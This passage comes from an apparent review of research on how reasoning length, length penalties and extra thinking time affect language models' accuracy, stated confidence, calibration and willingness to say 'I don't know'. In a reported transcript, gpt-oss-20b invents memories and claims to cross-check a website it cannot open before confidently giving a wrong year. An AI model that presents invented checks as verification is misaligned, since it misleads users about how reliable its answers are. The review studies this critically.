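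The penalty for this model was 0.0002 points for each token after the first complete answer, applied only if the answer was right. A 500-token recheck of a finished answer therefore loses 0.1 points. Fewer than 5% of first answers ever change, so few such rechecks can gain that much.

Training with this penalty shortened responses by 53% and raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 44.7% to 52.0%. Much of the gain probably came from finishing within the tests' limit of 8,192 tokens per response. On the 2024 AIME, the original model was still reasoning when it reached the limit in 73% of its responses. On MATH-500, where only 7% of its responses were cut off this way, accuracy fell slightly after training, from 85.1% to 84.7%.

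A penalty on total length is less selective about which reasoning it removes. L1's reasoning was about as long as that of Chang and colleagues' model, but 28% of it came after the first complete answer, compared with 14% for their model. The penalty had therefore removed more of the reasoning that leads to an answer and left more of the rechecking, which seldom changes the answer.

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, penalise reflection wherever it occurs. Their method, ARLCP, counts words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", and gives each response the reward

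reward = c × (1 − α₁ × f(reflection words) − α₂ × f(tokens))

where c is 1 or 0. The function f is 0.5 for a response that matches the average for correct responses to the same question, and it moves towards 1 above that average and towards 0 below it. The two weights always add up to 0.2, so a correct answer keeps at least 0.8 points. The weight on reflection is 0.05 for a response with up to 40 reflection words, 0.1 for up to 80 and 0.15 above that. Yu and colleagues describe the scheme as allowing more extensive reasoning on complex problems, but the weight on reflection is highest for the responses that reflect most.

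The reward still penalizes reflection and length less on hard questions, because wrong answers earn no reward. If a response is one standard deviation above average in both, the extra text has to raise the chance of a right answer by about 5 percentage points to be worthwhile when the model is otherwise right 98% of the time, but by less than 2 points when it is right 30% of the time.

On five mathematics benchmarks, ARLCP shortened the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's responses by 35.0% and raised its accuracy by 2.7 percentage points. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Yu and colleagues also tested each penalty alone:

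| Penalty | Accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection and length | +5.8 points | −53.1% |
| Reflection only | +5.6 points | −29.6% |
| Length only | +1.4 points | −58.1% |

Penalising reflection gave nearly all of the accuracy gain, which is surprising if rechecking is useful. Yu and colleagues argue that small models reflect too much, since their wrong answers contain more reflection words than their right ones. But that comparison mixes easy and hard questions. When Nyandwi and colleagues compared responses to the same question, they found that those with a self-correction were more likely to be right.

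The experiment didn't include a copy of the model rewarded only for correct answers, so some of the improvement may come from extra practice on 40,000 mathematics problems. A model can also earn ARLCP's reward by checking its work without using the listed words. The results therefore show that a model can use much less reflective language and become more accurate, but they are weaker evidence that checking itself was useless.

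### Training confidence instead of length

Teaching a model to recognise which of its answers are doubtful might save tokens more safely than a length penalty, if the penalty does most damage when the model can't tell. In *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop*, Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026) trained four reasoning models on confidence, with no reward for being brief.

The researchers let a model reason about a problem, stopped it at points before the word "Wait" and made it give an answer. They used the token probability of that answer as the confidence label, then trained the model to write this number after the words "my confidence in the answer so far is". Only the number counted in training, so the model was never trained to write shorter reasoning. During testing, they neither asked for its confidence nor stopped it early.

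After training on 600 AIME problems, the models used 10% to 19% fewer tokens on average across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. Average accuracy changed by at most about one percentage point. The largest saving on a single benchmark was 25%, for Qwen3-4B on school word problems.

The savings depended on the labels matching the reasoning. With the correct labels, Gemma's responses became 11.7% shorter and Nemotron's 9.7% shorter. When Hosseini and colleagues shuffled the labels among the training examples, Gemma's responses stayed the same length and Nemotron's became 4% longer. Labels that recorded only whether the current answer was right also worked less well, making Gemma's responses 5.9% longer and Nemotron's 2.9% shorter.

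The savings probably came partly from the models' tendency to keep reasoning long after reaching high confidence. After Nemotron first reached 95% confidence, it wrote a median of 1,766 more tokens, which improved accuracy very little. Its confidence was therefore a guide to when more checking would help. The trained models kept roughly the original mix of planning, calculating and verifying, whereas L1 and ThinkPrune changed it substantially.

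This does not show that the models became better calibrated. The labels came from the model's own probabilities rather than the answer key, so a model that assigns high probability to a wrong answer learns to report high confidence in it. Hosseini and colleagues measured how well Nemotron predicted these labels, which they say are not calibrated probabilities.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, used the answer key to set confidence labels. They had two small ordinary models answer each training question ten times, and used the share of right answers as the label. If seven of the ten were right, the model learned to state 70% after its answer. Only the stated confidence counted in training.

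The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 3B, which trained on GSM8K word problems but not on MATH-500.

| | GSM8K: before | After | MATH-500: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.7% | 71.3% | 41.2% | 56.6% |
| ECE | 0.207 | 0.057 | 0.473 | 0.178 |
| AUROC | 0.506 | 0.813 | 0.496 | 0.630 |
| Tokens per response | 227 | 289 | 417 | 559 |

The model also began to check its answers, mostly when its confidence was low. GPT-4.1 classified 20% of the model's GSM8K responses as containing self-verification, compared with under 1.5% before training. Responses with the lowest stated confidence were nearly five times as long as the original model's average and contained phrases such as "let me double-check".

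With random labels, responses averaged about 240 tokens and accuracy was about 69%, both close to the original model's. The extra checking therefore seems to depend on learning which questions are doubtful. Expected calibration error still fell to about 0.11, so roughly two thirds of that improvement did not require accurate labels. The model may simply have stopped claiming near-certainty on every question.

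Confidence training lengthened responses in Jang and colleagues' experiment, where the models wrote a few hundred tokens before training and almost never checked their answers. It shortened responses in Hosseini and colleagues' experiment, where the models wrote thousands of tokens before training and often continued after they were confident. Both results fit the idea that a model with a better sense of its own confidence checks its answers when checking helps. They also suggest that a developer can shorten reasoning without teaching a model to assert unchecked answers.

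### Abstention, and the missing test of calibration

Fewer checks would matter less if a brief model admitted when it didn't know. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with FaithEval questions that a supplied passage does not answer. The table shows how often models acknowledged that the answer was missing, before and after training for shorter or more selective reasoning. Of L1's two versions, the table covers the one that aims at an exact length.

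| Original model | Method | Acknowledged: before | After | Tokens: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | L1 | 51.0% | 34.6% | 1,125 | 395 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Thinkless | 53.2% | 36.4% | 487 | 691 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | L1 | 60.2% | 56.4% | 373 | 362 |
| Qwen3-8B | L1 | 75.8% | 79.0% | 523 | 373 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | O1-Pruner | 67.4% | 73.0% | 497 | 383 |

The smallest models answered unanswerable questions much more often, while the larger ones changed little or improved. Shorter responses alone can't explain this. Thinkless, which trains a model to choose when to think at length, made responses to these questions longer, yet the model acknowledged missing information far less often. Qwen3-8B's responses became 29% shorter, and it acknowledged missing information at least as often as before.

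L1's reward for correct answers is another possible cause, because it gives no credit for declining to answer. The comparison doesn't include a copy of the model trained with that reward but without the length target. It also lacks a matching set of answerable questions, so a model could raise its score just by declining more often.

Other research connects brevity with more abstention. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports this effect on tasks that leave out information the model needs. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), training on questions with missing premises greatly shortened reasoning, apparently because the model came to associate short responses with successful abstention. Because admitting ignorance takes few words, pressure to be brief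 can encourage abstention if the reward gives credit for abstaining.

No published study appears to have measured the calibration of models' stated confidence before and after training with a length penalty. Research on confidence and length without such training gives no clear prediction. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that changes in reasoning length did not consistently go with changes in confidence. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), extra context in the prompt shortened models' reasoning and made them give the highest confidence rating more often, but the context might have caused both changes.

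Qwen3-4B-Thinking's accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points under the tighter of Li and colleagues' two length targets. The model therefore became more overconfident unless its stated confidence fell by at least as much. They recorded accuracy and length but not confidence, which would have been useful to measure here.

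## Giving one model more time: what happens to its stated confidence

Researchers can isolate the effect of time on confidence by taking one trained model and changing only how much it reasons. Several groups have done this since early 2025, and their headline conclusions conflict. Some report that longer reasoning makes a model's confidence more useful, and others report that it makes the model overconfident.

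### How researchers impose a budget

To test whether extra reasoning changes a model's stated confidence, researchers have to vary the amount of reasoning on the same questions, because models usually write more on harder ones. Zeng and colleagues sorted answers to science questions by length and found that longer chains of reasoning went with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, especially in DeepSeek-R1. This doesn't show that extra reasoning lowers confidence, since harder questions could cause both the longer reasoning and the lower confidence.

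The most direct method is a token limit. When the reasoning reaches the limit, a program inserts the marker that ends it, and the model has to answer with what it has worked out so far. Some products offer the limit as a setting. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, accepts a thinking budget of 0 to 24,576 tokens.

Token limits can cause problems when a model doesn't adapt to them. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked models for numerical estimates and their uncertainty. At the lowest effort setting, DeepSeek's reasoning model had 2,000 tokens and gave no valid response to 88.8% of the questions because it spent them all on reasoning. The questions it answered tended to be easier, so its estimates scored better at low effort than at high effort.

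A limit can only stop a model early. To make a model continue, researchers replace an early end marker with the word "Wait". Podolak and Verma used this method, which comes from the developers of a model called s1.

Effort settings leave the amount of reasoning to the model and its developer, so the same label can mean different things. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) notes that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 offer four levels, while the highest level for Gemini 3.1 Pro is "high". When models had to pick the right dictionary meaning of a word, moving from the lowest to the highest level raised GPT-5.5's accuracy only from 95.0% to 95.6%, but the small GPT-5 Nano's from 77.0% to 84.3%.

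A researcher can also ask in the prompt for more or less reasoning. This gives the least control, because the model may not comply and the wording of the request could itself affect confidence.

### More reasoning on competition mathematics

Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025) reported the best-known favourable result in *Is That Your Final Answer?*. They tested s1-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. Each model answered under 76 token budgets, from 500 to 8,000 in steps of 100. They enforced each budget exactly by cutting the reasoning off or adding "Wait" to extend it.

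The measure of confidence was the token probability of the final answer, not adjusted for length. AIME answers are all numbers from 000 to 999 with the same number of tokens, so answer length can't distort the comparison. The program accepted an answer only if its confidence passed a threshold of 0, 0.5 or 0.95. Otherwise the question counted as unanswered, even though the model had not declined to answer.

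With a threshold of 0, every answer counted, and accuracy rose with the budget. With higher thresholds, the models answered nothing at small budgets and more as the budget grew. The average confidence of DeepSeek's right answers increased with the budget, even though larger budgets kept adding newly solved problems to that group.

Among the answers that passed a high threshold, however, accuracy sometimes fell as the budget grew. Whether this matters depends on the penalty for an error, so Jurayj and colleagues scored the models in three ways. A right answer always earned 1 point and an unanswered question 0. A wrong answer lost nothing under "exam odds", 1 point under "Jeopardy odds" and 20 points under "high-stakes odds". The break-even confidence is therefore 50% under Jeopardy odds and about 95% under high-stakes odds.

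Suppose five answers pass the threshold at a small budget and all are right, while 20 pass at a large budget and 17 are right. Accuracy falls from 100% to 85%. The larger budget raises the score from 5 to 17 under exam odds and from 5 to 14 under Jeopardy odds, but lowers it from 5 to −43 under high-stakes odds.

In the experiment, under Jeopardy odds, both models scored much higher with the 0.95 threshold than when every answer was accepted. DeepSeek's model also did much better than s1 at large budgets under these odds, although the two were about equal when errors carried no penalty. Two models can therefore gain similar accuracy from extra time even though one model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than the other's.

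The experiment uses so few problems that each one changes accuracy by more than 3 percentage points. Jurayj and colleagues also chose the AIME because extra reasoning improves performance on it most consistently, so it is a favourable case.

The measure of confidence is also limited because low confidence at a small budget may show mainly that the calculation is unfinished. A model interrupted halfway through a calculation has to guess a number, and no single number is likely to get a high probability. A model whose reasoning has just ended with "so the answer is 204" only has to copy it. Low confidence is still a useful warning, but giving it doesn't require the model to judge whether a finished calculation is correct.

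*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) looked at wrong answers more directly. It stopped Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images as well as text, at successive points in its reasoning about mathematics problems with pictures, and measured the probability the model assigned to its eventual answer. This probability grew at about the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong, so on average the reasoning did not widen the gap in probability between right and wrong answers.

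The two results are compatible. Jurayj and colleagues recorded whichever answer the model gave at each budget, so a wrong answer could become a right one as the budget grew. *The Cost of Reasoning* followed only the final answer, which leaves out the benefit of changing answers.

### Questions that stay wrong at every effort level

Mei and colleagues asked two reasoning models from early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to state their confidence from 0 to 100, and compared low, medium and high effort. OpenAI offered the three levels as a setting. Claude took a token budget instead, so the researchers estimated how many tokens each level involved and set Claude's budget to that amount. The questions came from five sets, including the science questions in GPQA and the obscure facts in SimpleQA.

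The summary of their paper says that models become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning. But on average across the five sets, deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. The overall improvement hides large differences between sets:

- On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points and lowered ECE by 5.5. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence must have risen by about 5 points. Calibration improved because accuracy rose about twice as much as confidence did.
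- On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that the models already answered well, neither accuracy nor ECE changed much.
- On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose much more, so confidence must have gone up without enough new right answers to justify it.

Across all five sets combined, a growing share of answers had a stated confidence between 85% and 100%, but accuracy fell among those with 90% to 95% confidence.

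Mei and colleagues then selected the questions that a model got wrong at all three effort levels. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the ECE equals the model's average stated confidence, and rising accuracy can't hide overconfidence. From low to high effort, average confidence rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. This is direct evidence that more reasoning can make a model more confident in its wrong answers, although the effect in Claude is small.

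Mei and colleagues say confidence rises because deeper reasoning reinforces the misguided thinking behind a wrong answer. The published version of their paper adds that the model's probabilities may become concentrated on the most likely path, which increases confidence without increasing accuracy. They didn't test either mechanism. They also cite psychology experiments in which people who had more time to think became more confident, even when their answers stayed the same.

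A question counted as wrong at every effort level even if the model gave three different wrong answers, so the models may not have repeated the same mistake. The models also followed the required answer format less often at higher effort, especially on scientific questions, so the sets of usable answers differed slightly between levels.

*Beyond Calibration* (2026), which used a different design, reports the opposite trend. Models rated their confidence before and after solving each problem, and two annotators then sorted 200 wrong answers by the kind of mistake. Average confidence was generally lower after solving, so working through a problem seems to have revealed some of its difficulty even when the answer was wrong. But this study compared no attempt with a full attempt, while Mei and colleagues compared attempts of different lengths. A model could become less confident when it first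 meets the difficulty and then more confident as it keeps writing.

### Predicting how confident experts are

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, reached the most negative conclusion, but unlike the other studies, theirs measured how well models predict scientists' confidence. In reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), scientists label many statements as having low, medium, high or very high confidence, depending on the evidence and how far experts agree about it. Lacombe and colleagues removed the labels from 300 of these statements and asked models to predict them.

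To measure overconfidence, they scored the four labels from 0 to 3 and compared the model's average with the experts' average. Predicting "high" where the scientists wrote "medium" counts toward overconfidence. This measures whether the model overrates the evidence for scientific claims, not how sure it is of its own predictions. If a model internally gave its "high" predictions a 40% chance of being correct, and 40% of them were, it would be well calibrated but could still overrate the evidence on average.

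Lacombe and colleagues varied Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking budget from zero to its maximum. On the climate statements, the model's overconfidence rose from 6% with no reasoning to 21.3% with a budget of 384 tokens. They repeated the test with 1,053 substances and other exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified by the strength of evidence that they cause cancer. On these, overconfidence rose from 15.6% to 35.6% with a budget of 320 tokens.

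Accuracy did not improve enough to compensate. On the climate statements, it rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a budget of 64 to 192 tokens, a gain of only ten statements. It then dropped to about 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget. On the cancer data, accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as the model began to reason and ended at 62.2%.

These results are good evidence that this model rated scientific claims as better supported after reasoning about them. This may be because arguing for a plausible-sounding claim is easier than remembering which studies are missing. A model that overrates evidence this way might well overrate its own answers too, but that would need a separate test.

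Search improved performance far more than reasoning did. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could search the web, its accuracy reached 88.3%, and its average was much closer to the experts'. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than the length of reasoning. But the IPCC prints each label directly after the statement, so the model could have found the answer by searching. The result doesn't show how much access to evidence would help a model assess a claim that no expert has labelled.

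### The lock-in theory

In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) offer a theory of how extra reasoning could produce overconfidence. They predict that expected calibration error (ECE) first falls as the reasoning budget grows, because a little reasoning corrects careless errors, and then rises again beyond some point.

They explain the rise with a model of "hypothesis lock-in". A language model starts with a first idea about the answer. Each new token depends on the text before it, so the reasoning that follows tends to support that idea. The language model states higher confidence as the supporting text accumulates. Whether the answer is right depends only on the first idea, which doesn't change.

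For instance, if the first idea is right 60% of the time and stated confidence grows from 65% to 90%, overconfidence grows from 5 to 30 percentage points. The lock-in assumption does not explain the first half of the U, though, because reasoning can't correct careless errors if the first idea never changes. ECE could fall at first only if the model began underconfident and its confidence then rose to match its accuracy, before rising past it.

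Other evidence supports lock-in as a tendency. Kang and colleagues found that over 90% of reflections left an answer unchanged. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a case in which gpt-oss-20b went from "maybe in 2005" to "fairly sure" of that wrong year when given more effort. But Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that models sometimes abandon their first idea. In the Cleisthenes example, the model's confidence fell when it raised a rival answer.

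Their own experiment used 47 trick questions and two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, neither of which is a reasoning model. One question was whether all C are A, given that all A are B and all B are C. They set the budget by prompting for a direct answer, two or three sentences of reasoning, a step-by-step solution, or several approaches with checks. They tested the larger model only with direct answers, so only the smaller model's results bear on the theory.

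The table shows its results.

| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 points | 0.044 |
| Two or three sentences | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 | 0.104 |
| Step by step | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 | 0.050 |
| Several approaches, with checks | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 | 0.015 |

The reported ECE rises and then falls, the reverse of the predicted curve. But the reported values can't be right for these answers, because ECE can never be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. With direct answers, that difference is 0.493, over ten times the reported ECE.

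The other columns are clearer. Confidence was already above 95% with no reasoning, and the longest reasoning added only 3 points. Accuracy rose by almost 28 points, so overconfidence halved. The model sometimes repeated an error, and it answered "yes" to the question about A, B and C with complete confidence with no reasoning and again with a few sentences. Overall, though, these results give more support to the view that reasoning reduces overconfidence than to the theory.

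Even that conclusion is uncertain. Only 574 of 1,368 replies had a usable answer and confidence, and the program may be more likely to fail to read a reply when the model's confidence is low. The longest prompt also told the model to check its work, so the benefit may come from that instruction as much as from the extra tokens.

### Length and wording

*Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* tested whether the length of the reasoning or its wording better predicts confidence. It covered seven models, five of them reasoning models, and 21,500 multiple-choice questions. After each chain of reasoning, the researchers added "So, the answer is" and recorded the probability of the option the model chose.

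In most models, the estimated effect of longer reasoning on confidence was close to zero, and its direction varied across models. The same was true when the models rated their own confidence from 1 to 10.

The researchers used a regression to predict confidence from how often each phrase of one to five words appears. Across several models, "final answer" predicted higher confidence, while "mistake" and "perhaps" predicted lower confidence. The results for longer phrases were less intuitive. In a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, "really stuck" predicted lower confidence, as expected, but "options hmm" and "answer wait let" predicted higher confidence. Adding "Wait" to prolong a model's reasoning may therefore affect its confidence independently of the extra time.

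The researchers then told the models to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence. ECE fell in six of the seven models and did not change in the seventh. When they banned random phrases instead, ECE rose in all seven, so the choice of phrases seems to matter. But telling the models to use the confident phrases also lowered ECE in five of the seven, which is hard to explain if the phrases cause overconfidence. The evidence that wording predicts confidence is therefore stronger than the evidence that wording causes confidence.

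The finding about length is also limited because the researchers didn't set a budget, so length varied with the question and with the instructions about phrases. Hard questions could make reasoning longer and confidence lower, which would hide any increase in confidence from the extra time.

### Why the results differ

The type of question accounts for much of the disagreement. Mei and colleagues' results for GPQA and SimpleQA are the best evidence for this because they come from the same models at the same effort levels. With more tokens, a model can often work out the answer to a science problem. If a question asks for a date the model never learned, more reasoning only adds text that sounds like support, without adding information.

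Longer reasoning also helps when a question has several right answers and the model has to find all of them. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that models using short chains of reasoning stayed highly confident as such questions became more complex, even though they found a much smaller share of the answers. Models using long chains became less confident as complexity rose.

The division between reasoning and recall isn't perfect. *Beyond Calibration* found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much less well calibrated on logic questions after solving them than before, even though reasoning should help with logic.

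The studies also measured different kinds of confidence. Jurayj and colleagues used the probability of the answer's tokens, Mei and colleagues a stated number, and Lacombe and colleagues a judgment about scientific evidence. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), a measure based on answer probabilities was consistently better than stated confidence at separating right from wrong answers in ordinary models. In reasoning models, stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons, probably because a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread through its chain of reasoning and little of it remains when it writes the answer. But in both kinds of model, stated confidence reflected the model's commitment to its answer more than whether the answer was right.

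Looking only at wrong answers also changes the result. Suppose a model at low effort states 80% confidence on each of 100 questions and gets 50 right. At high effort it states 87% on each and gets 70 right, including the original 50. Its overconfidence has fallen from 30 points to 17, and the user sees 20 fewer errors. But on the 30 questions it got wrong both times, its confidence has risen by 7 points, as it did for o3-mini.

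If confidence rises equally on right and wrong answers, it still ranks them as well as before, and a user could compensate by requiring a higher stated confidence before accepting an answer. The rise does more harm if confidence increases more on wrong answers than on right ones. ECE on wrong answers alone can't distinguish these cases, so a study would also need to report confidence on the questions that a model got right at every level.

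Model size probably matters, but the evidence is thin. Llama-3.1-8B was so confident from the start that its confidence had almost no room to rise. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models were better calibrated than ordinary ones, and that the gap was greater in larger models. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, the choice of model affected the quality of the uncertainty estimates more than the effort level did.

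Strong models may also have less to gain. *QuantSightBench* (2026) asked models to forecast quantities by giving a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. More effort generally made the ranges narrower and more reliable, but GPT-5.1, which was already good at the task, improved very little. Its results suggest that extra reasoning can narrow ranges without making them contain the true value more often, which is another form of unjustified confidence.

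The amount of extra time varies widely between studies. Gemini's overconfidence on climate statements rose within the first 384 tokens, while the smallest budget that Jurayj and colleagues tested was 500. At higher effort, the benefit often seems to level off. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.141 for GPT-5 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard level and 0.121 at high effort. GPT-5.2's estimates in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* also improved from low to medium effort but gained little from high effort. Because these scores depend on accuracy as well as calibration, the early gains don't show that the models became more cautious.

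### Spending the time on finding flaws

Mei and colleagues also tried using extra time to reassess confidence. After a model had answered and stated its confidence, a fresh copy of the model read the reasoning and stated a new confidence in the same answer. The copy was not asked for a new answer, so any change in calibration came from the change in confidence alone.

In one example, the model was asked which year Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from the sculptor Richard Serra. The correct answer was 1969. On the first pass, the model answered 1961 with 75% confidence, based on roughly when the two artists were active. On the second pass, it noted that this relied on "inexact biographical guesses" and lowered its confidence to 20%.

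The second copy's instructions made a large difference. Prompting it only to reason about its uncertainty raised average ECE slightly. Prompting it to find flaws lowered average ECE, with the largest improvement on SimpleQA, where higher effort had made calibration worse. Hiding the first confidence from the second copy made it even more cautious. On the easier StrategyQA questions, this caution raised ECE slightly, presumably because the model also became less confident in some of its right answers.

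The benefit also depended on the model. Calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident after reading its own reasoning. The share of its answers with 90% to 95% confidence nearly doubled.

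## Answering or saying "I don't know" at low and high effort

Few people ask a chatbot to state its confidence as a percentage. They see either an answer or "I don't know", and extra reasoning can change which one they get. Mei and colleagues found that confidence in wrong answers can rise with reasoning effort, so a model might also answer questions it would otherwise have declined.

### Confidence and a threshold

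A model says "I don't know" when its confidence in its best answer falls below a threshold. A model with 40% confidence and a threshold of 50% declines to answer. It will answer if more reasoning raises its confidence to 60%, or if its threshold drops to 30%.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models really use their confidence in this way. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. Each model first had to pick an option, and its confidence was the token probability of that option, after a correction fitted on other questions. The researchers then repeated the questions with a fifth option, for declining, and fitted the formula

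P(decline) = σ(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × ease)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and ease is the share of 20 runs in which GPT-4o got the question right. The threshold, the confidence at which the model declines to answer half the time, is −(β₀ + β₂ × ease) / β₁.

In the four models analysed, confidence had roughly ten times as large an effect on whether a model declined to answer as other factors, such as the question's topic or how easily a search could find relevant text. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, was excluded because it declined only 4% of the questions.

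They also changed Gemma 3 27B's confidence directly. They compared its internal activity on questions where it was more and less confident, then added the difference to its activity on new questions or subtracted it. Adding the difference made Gemma decline less often, and subtracting it made Gemma decline more often. Most of the effect seemed to come from a change in confidence rather than in the threshold for answering. However, they picked the confident cases by how far the best option's probability exceeded that of declining, so the added activity may partly represent willingness to answer.

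In the last experiment, models were told to decline when their confidence was below a stated threshold, and they used their confidence to do so. An instruction in the prompt can therefore change the threshold, at least in large models. The small model that Wu and colleagues trained briefly with stated thresholds declined about equally often at all of them.

Most of these models could write only three tokens per answer, so the experiments don't show how reasoning affects confidence or the threshold. Measuring abstention alone wouldn't separate the two effects. Suppose β₀ is 4 and β₁ is −8, and ignore ease. The threshold is then 50%, and a model with 40% confidence declines 69% of the time. If reasoning raises its confidence to 60%, it declines 31% of the time. The result is the same if its confidence stays at 40% but the threshold drops to 30%. In the first case the model may have remembered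 something useful, while in the second it only gives guesses that it used to withhold.

### Longer reasoning on factual questions

James Zhao, Bryan Hooi and See-Kiong Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 12 reasoning models on 800 questions from SimpleQA and 824 from FRAMES. FRAMES questions often require several facts; one asks which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died. The models could not search for answers.

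Five of the models had effort settings and two accepted a thinking budget. The researchers made the remaining five reason for longer by adding "Wait". They told most models to answer only when sure and otherwise say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined over 80% of the questions with this instruction, so the researchers dropped it for those two.

More reasoning rarely led to more correct answers. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about ten times as much reasoning at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy hardly changed. GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, gained about 5 percentage points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, but did not improve further at high effort. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash improved consistently, mainly because its smallest budget of 256 tokens often ended its reasoning too early.

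The share of SimpleQA questions answered wrongly changed more. It rose by 25 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b, over 15 for GPT-5 mini, 12 for o3-mini and 10 for Gemini. It fell by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by over 12 for a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. The remaining models showed no consistent trend across the two question sets.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng then compared each model's responses to the same questions at low and high reasoning effort. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors on SimpleQA were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. For Gemini, the share was 76.5%. Abstention also explains most of the improvements. When Grok-3 mini avoided an error at high effort, it declined to answer in 93.1% of cases and answered correctly in 6.9%.

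These shares partly reflect how hard the questions are. Suppose a model gets 5% of questions right and declines 60%. Abstentions then make up 92% of its responses that aren't wrong, so if extra reasoning turned a random sample of these into errors, about 92% of the new errors would replace abstentions. The change in totals is better evidence that gpt-oss-20b became much more willing to answer at high effort without knowing much more. It gave wrong answers to another quarter of the SimpleQA questions, while its accuracy improved little or not at all.

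### How a guess turned into a memory

In one pair of transcripts, for example, gpt-oss-20b was asked when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, a scientific society for artificial intelligence. The correct year is 1993. At low effort, the model considered 2011, 2012 and 2014 in a few lines, wrote "I'm uncertain" and declined to answer.

At high effort, the model began with similar doubts and proposed 2008 and 2004 before it reached "maybe in 2005". It then wrote that it recalled reading a sentence announcing his fellowship in that year, and imagined an entry for 2005 on his CV. It repeated several times that the user wanted an answer only if it was sure, and proposed to "cross-check with other sources". For this it chose the society's website, which it could not open but claimed to remember. It ended "fairly sure" and answered 2005.

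The model had only its own memory to check against, though every step in this transcript looks like a check. It treated each new sentence as further evidence. The instruction to answer only when sure did not change, so the model's confidence seems to have risen past the threshold in this case. The example only partly fits Hiremath and Hiremath's lock-in theory, because the model tried other years before settling on 2005.

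Gemini's extra errors may have a simpler cause. When asked how much bond a man posted after a 2006 arrest in Florida, it used up its 256 tokens before naming an amount, and declined to answer. With 512 tokens, it wrote that several news organisations all reported $2 million, although it couldn't consult any of them, and gave that as its answer. The correct amount was $3,000. The smaller budget prevented an error only because the model had not yet reached a guess.

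These are two examples that the researchers chose, and a written chain of reasoning may not show everything that determined the answer.

### Some reasoning compared with none

Zhao, Hooi and Ng also compared five models with thinking on and off. GPT-5 mini's thinking can't be turned off, so they compared its minimal setting, which produces few or no reasoning tokens, with low effort. The table gives percentages of all questions, and "Declined" is the remainder after right and wrong answers.

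| Model | Thinking | SimpleQA: right | Wrong | Declined | FRAMES: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Minimal | 15.0 | 82.4 | 2.6 | 22.0 | 61.9 | 16.1 |
| | Low | 22.1 | 40.6 | 37.3 | 47.1 | 30.8 | 22.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 12.6 | 29.1 | 58.3 | 16.9 | 25.1 | 58.0 |
| | On | 28.6 | 59.3 | 12.1 | 51.0 | 34.7 | 14.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Off | 23.0 | 37.5 | 39.5 | 50.4 | 42.0 | 7.6 |
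| | On | 27.8 | 46.0 | 26.2 | 54.6 | 38.4 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 3.8 | 77.1 | 19.1 | 8.3 | 64.3 | 27.4 |
| | On | 3.3 | 30.0 | 66.7 | 17.0 | 37.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | Off | 4.0 | 48.6 | 47.4 | 8.6 | 37.0 | 54.4 |
| | On | 3.4 | 33.1 | 63.5 | 18.3 | 34.1 | 47.6 |

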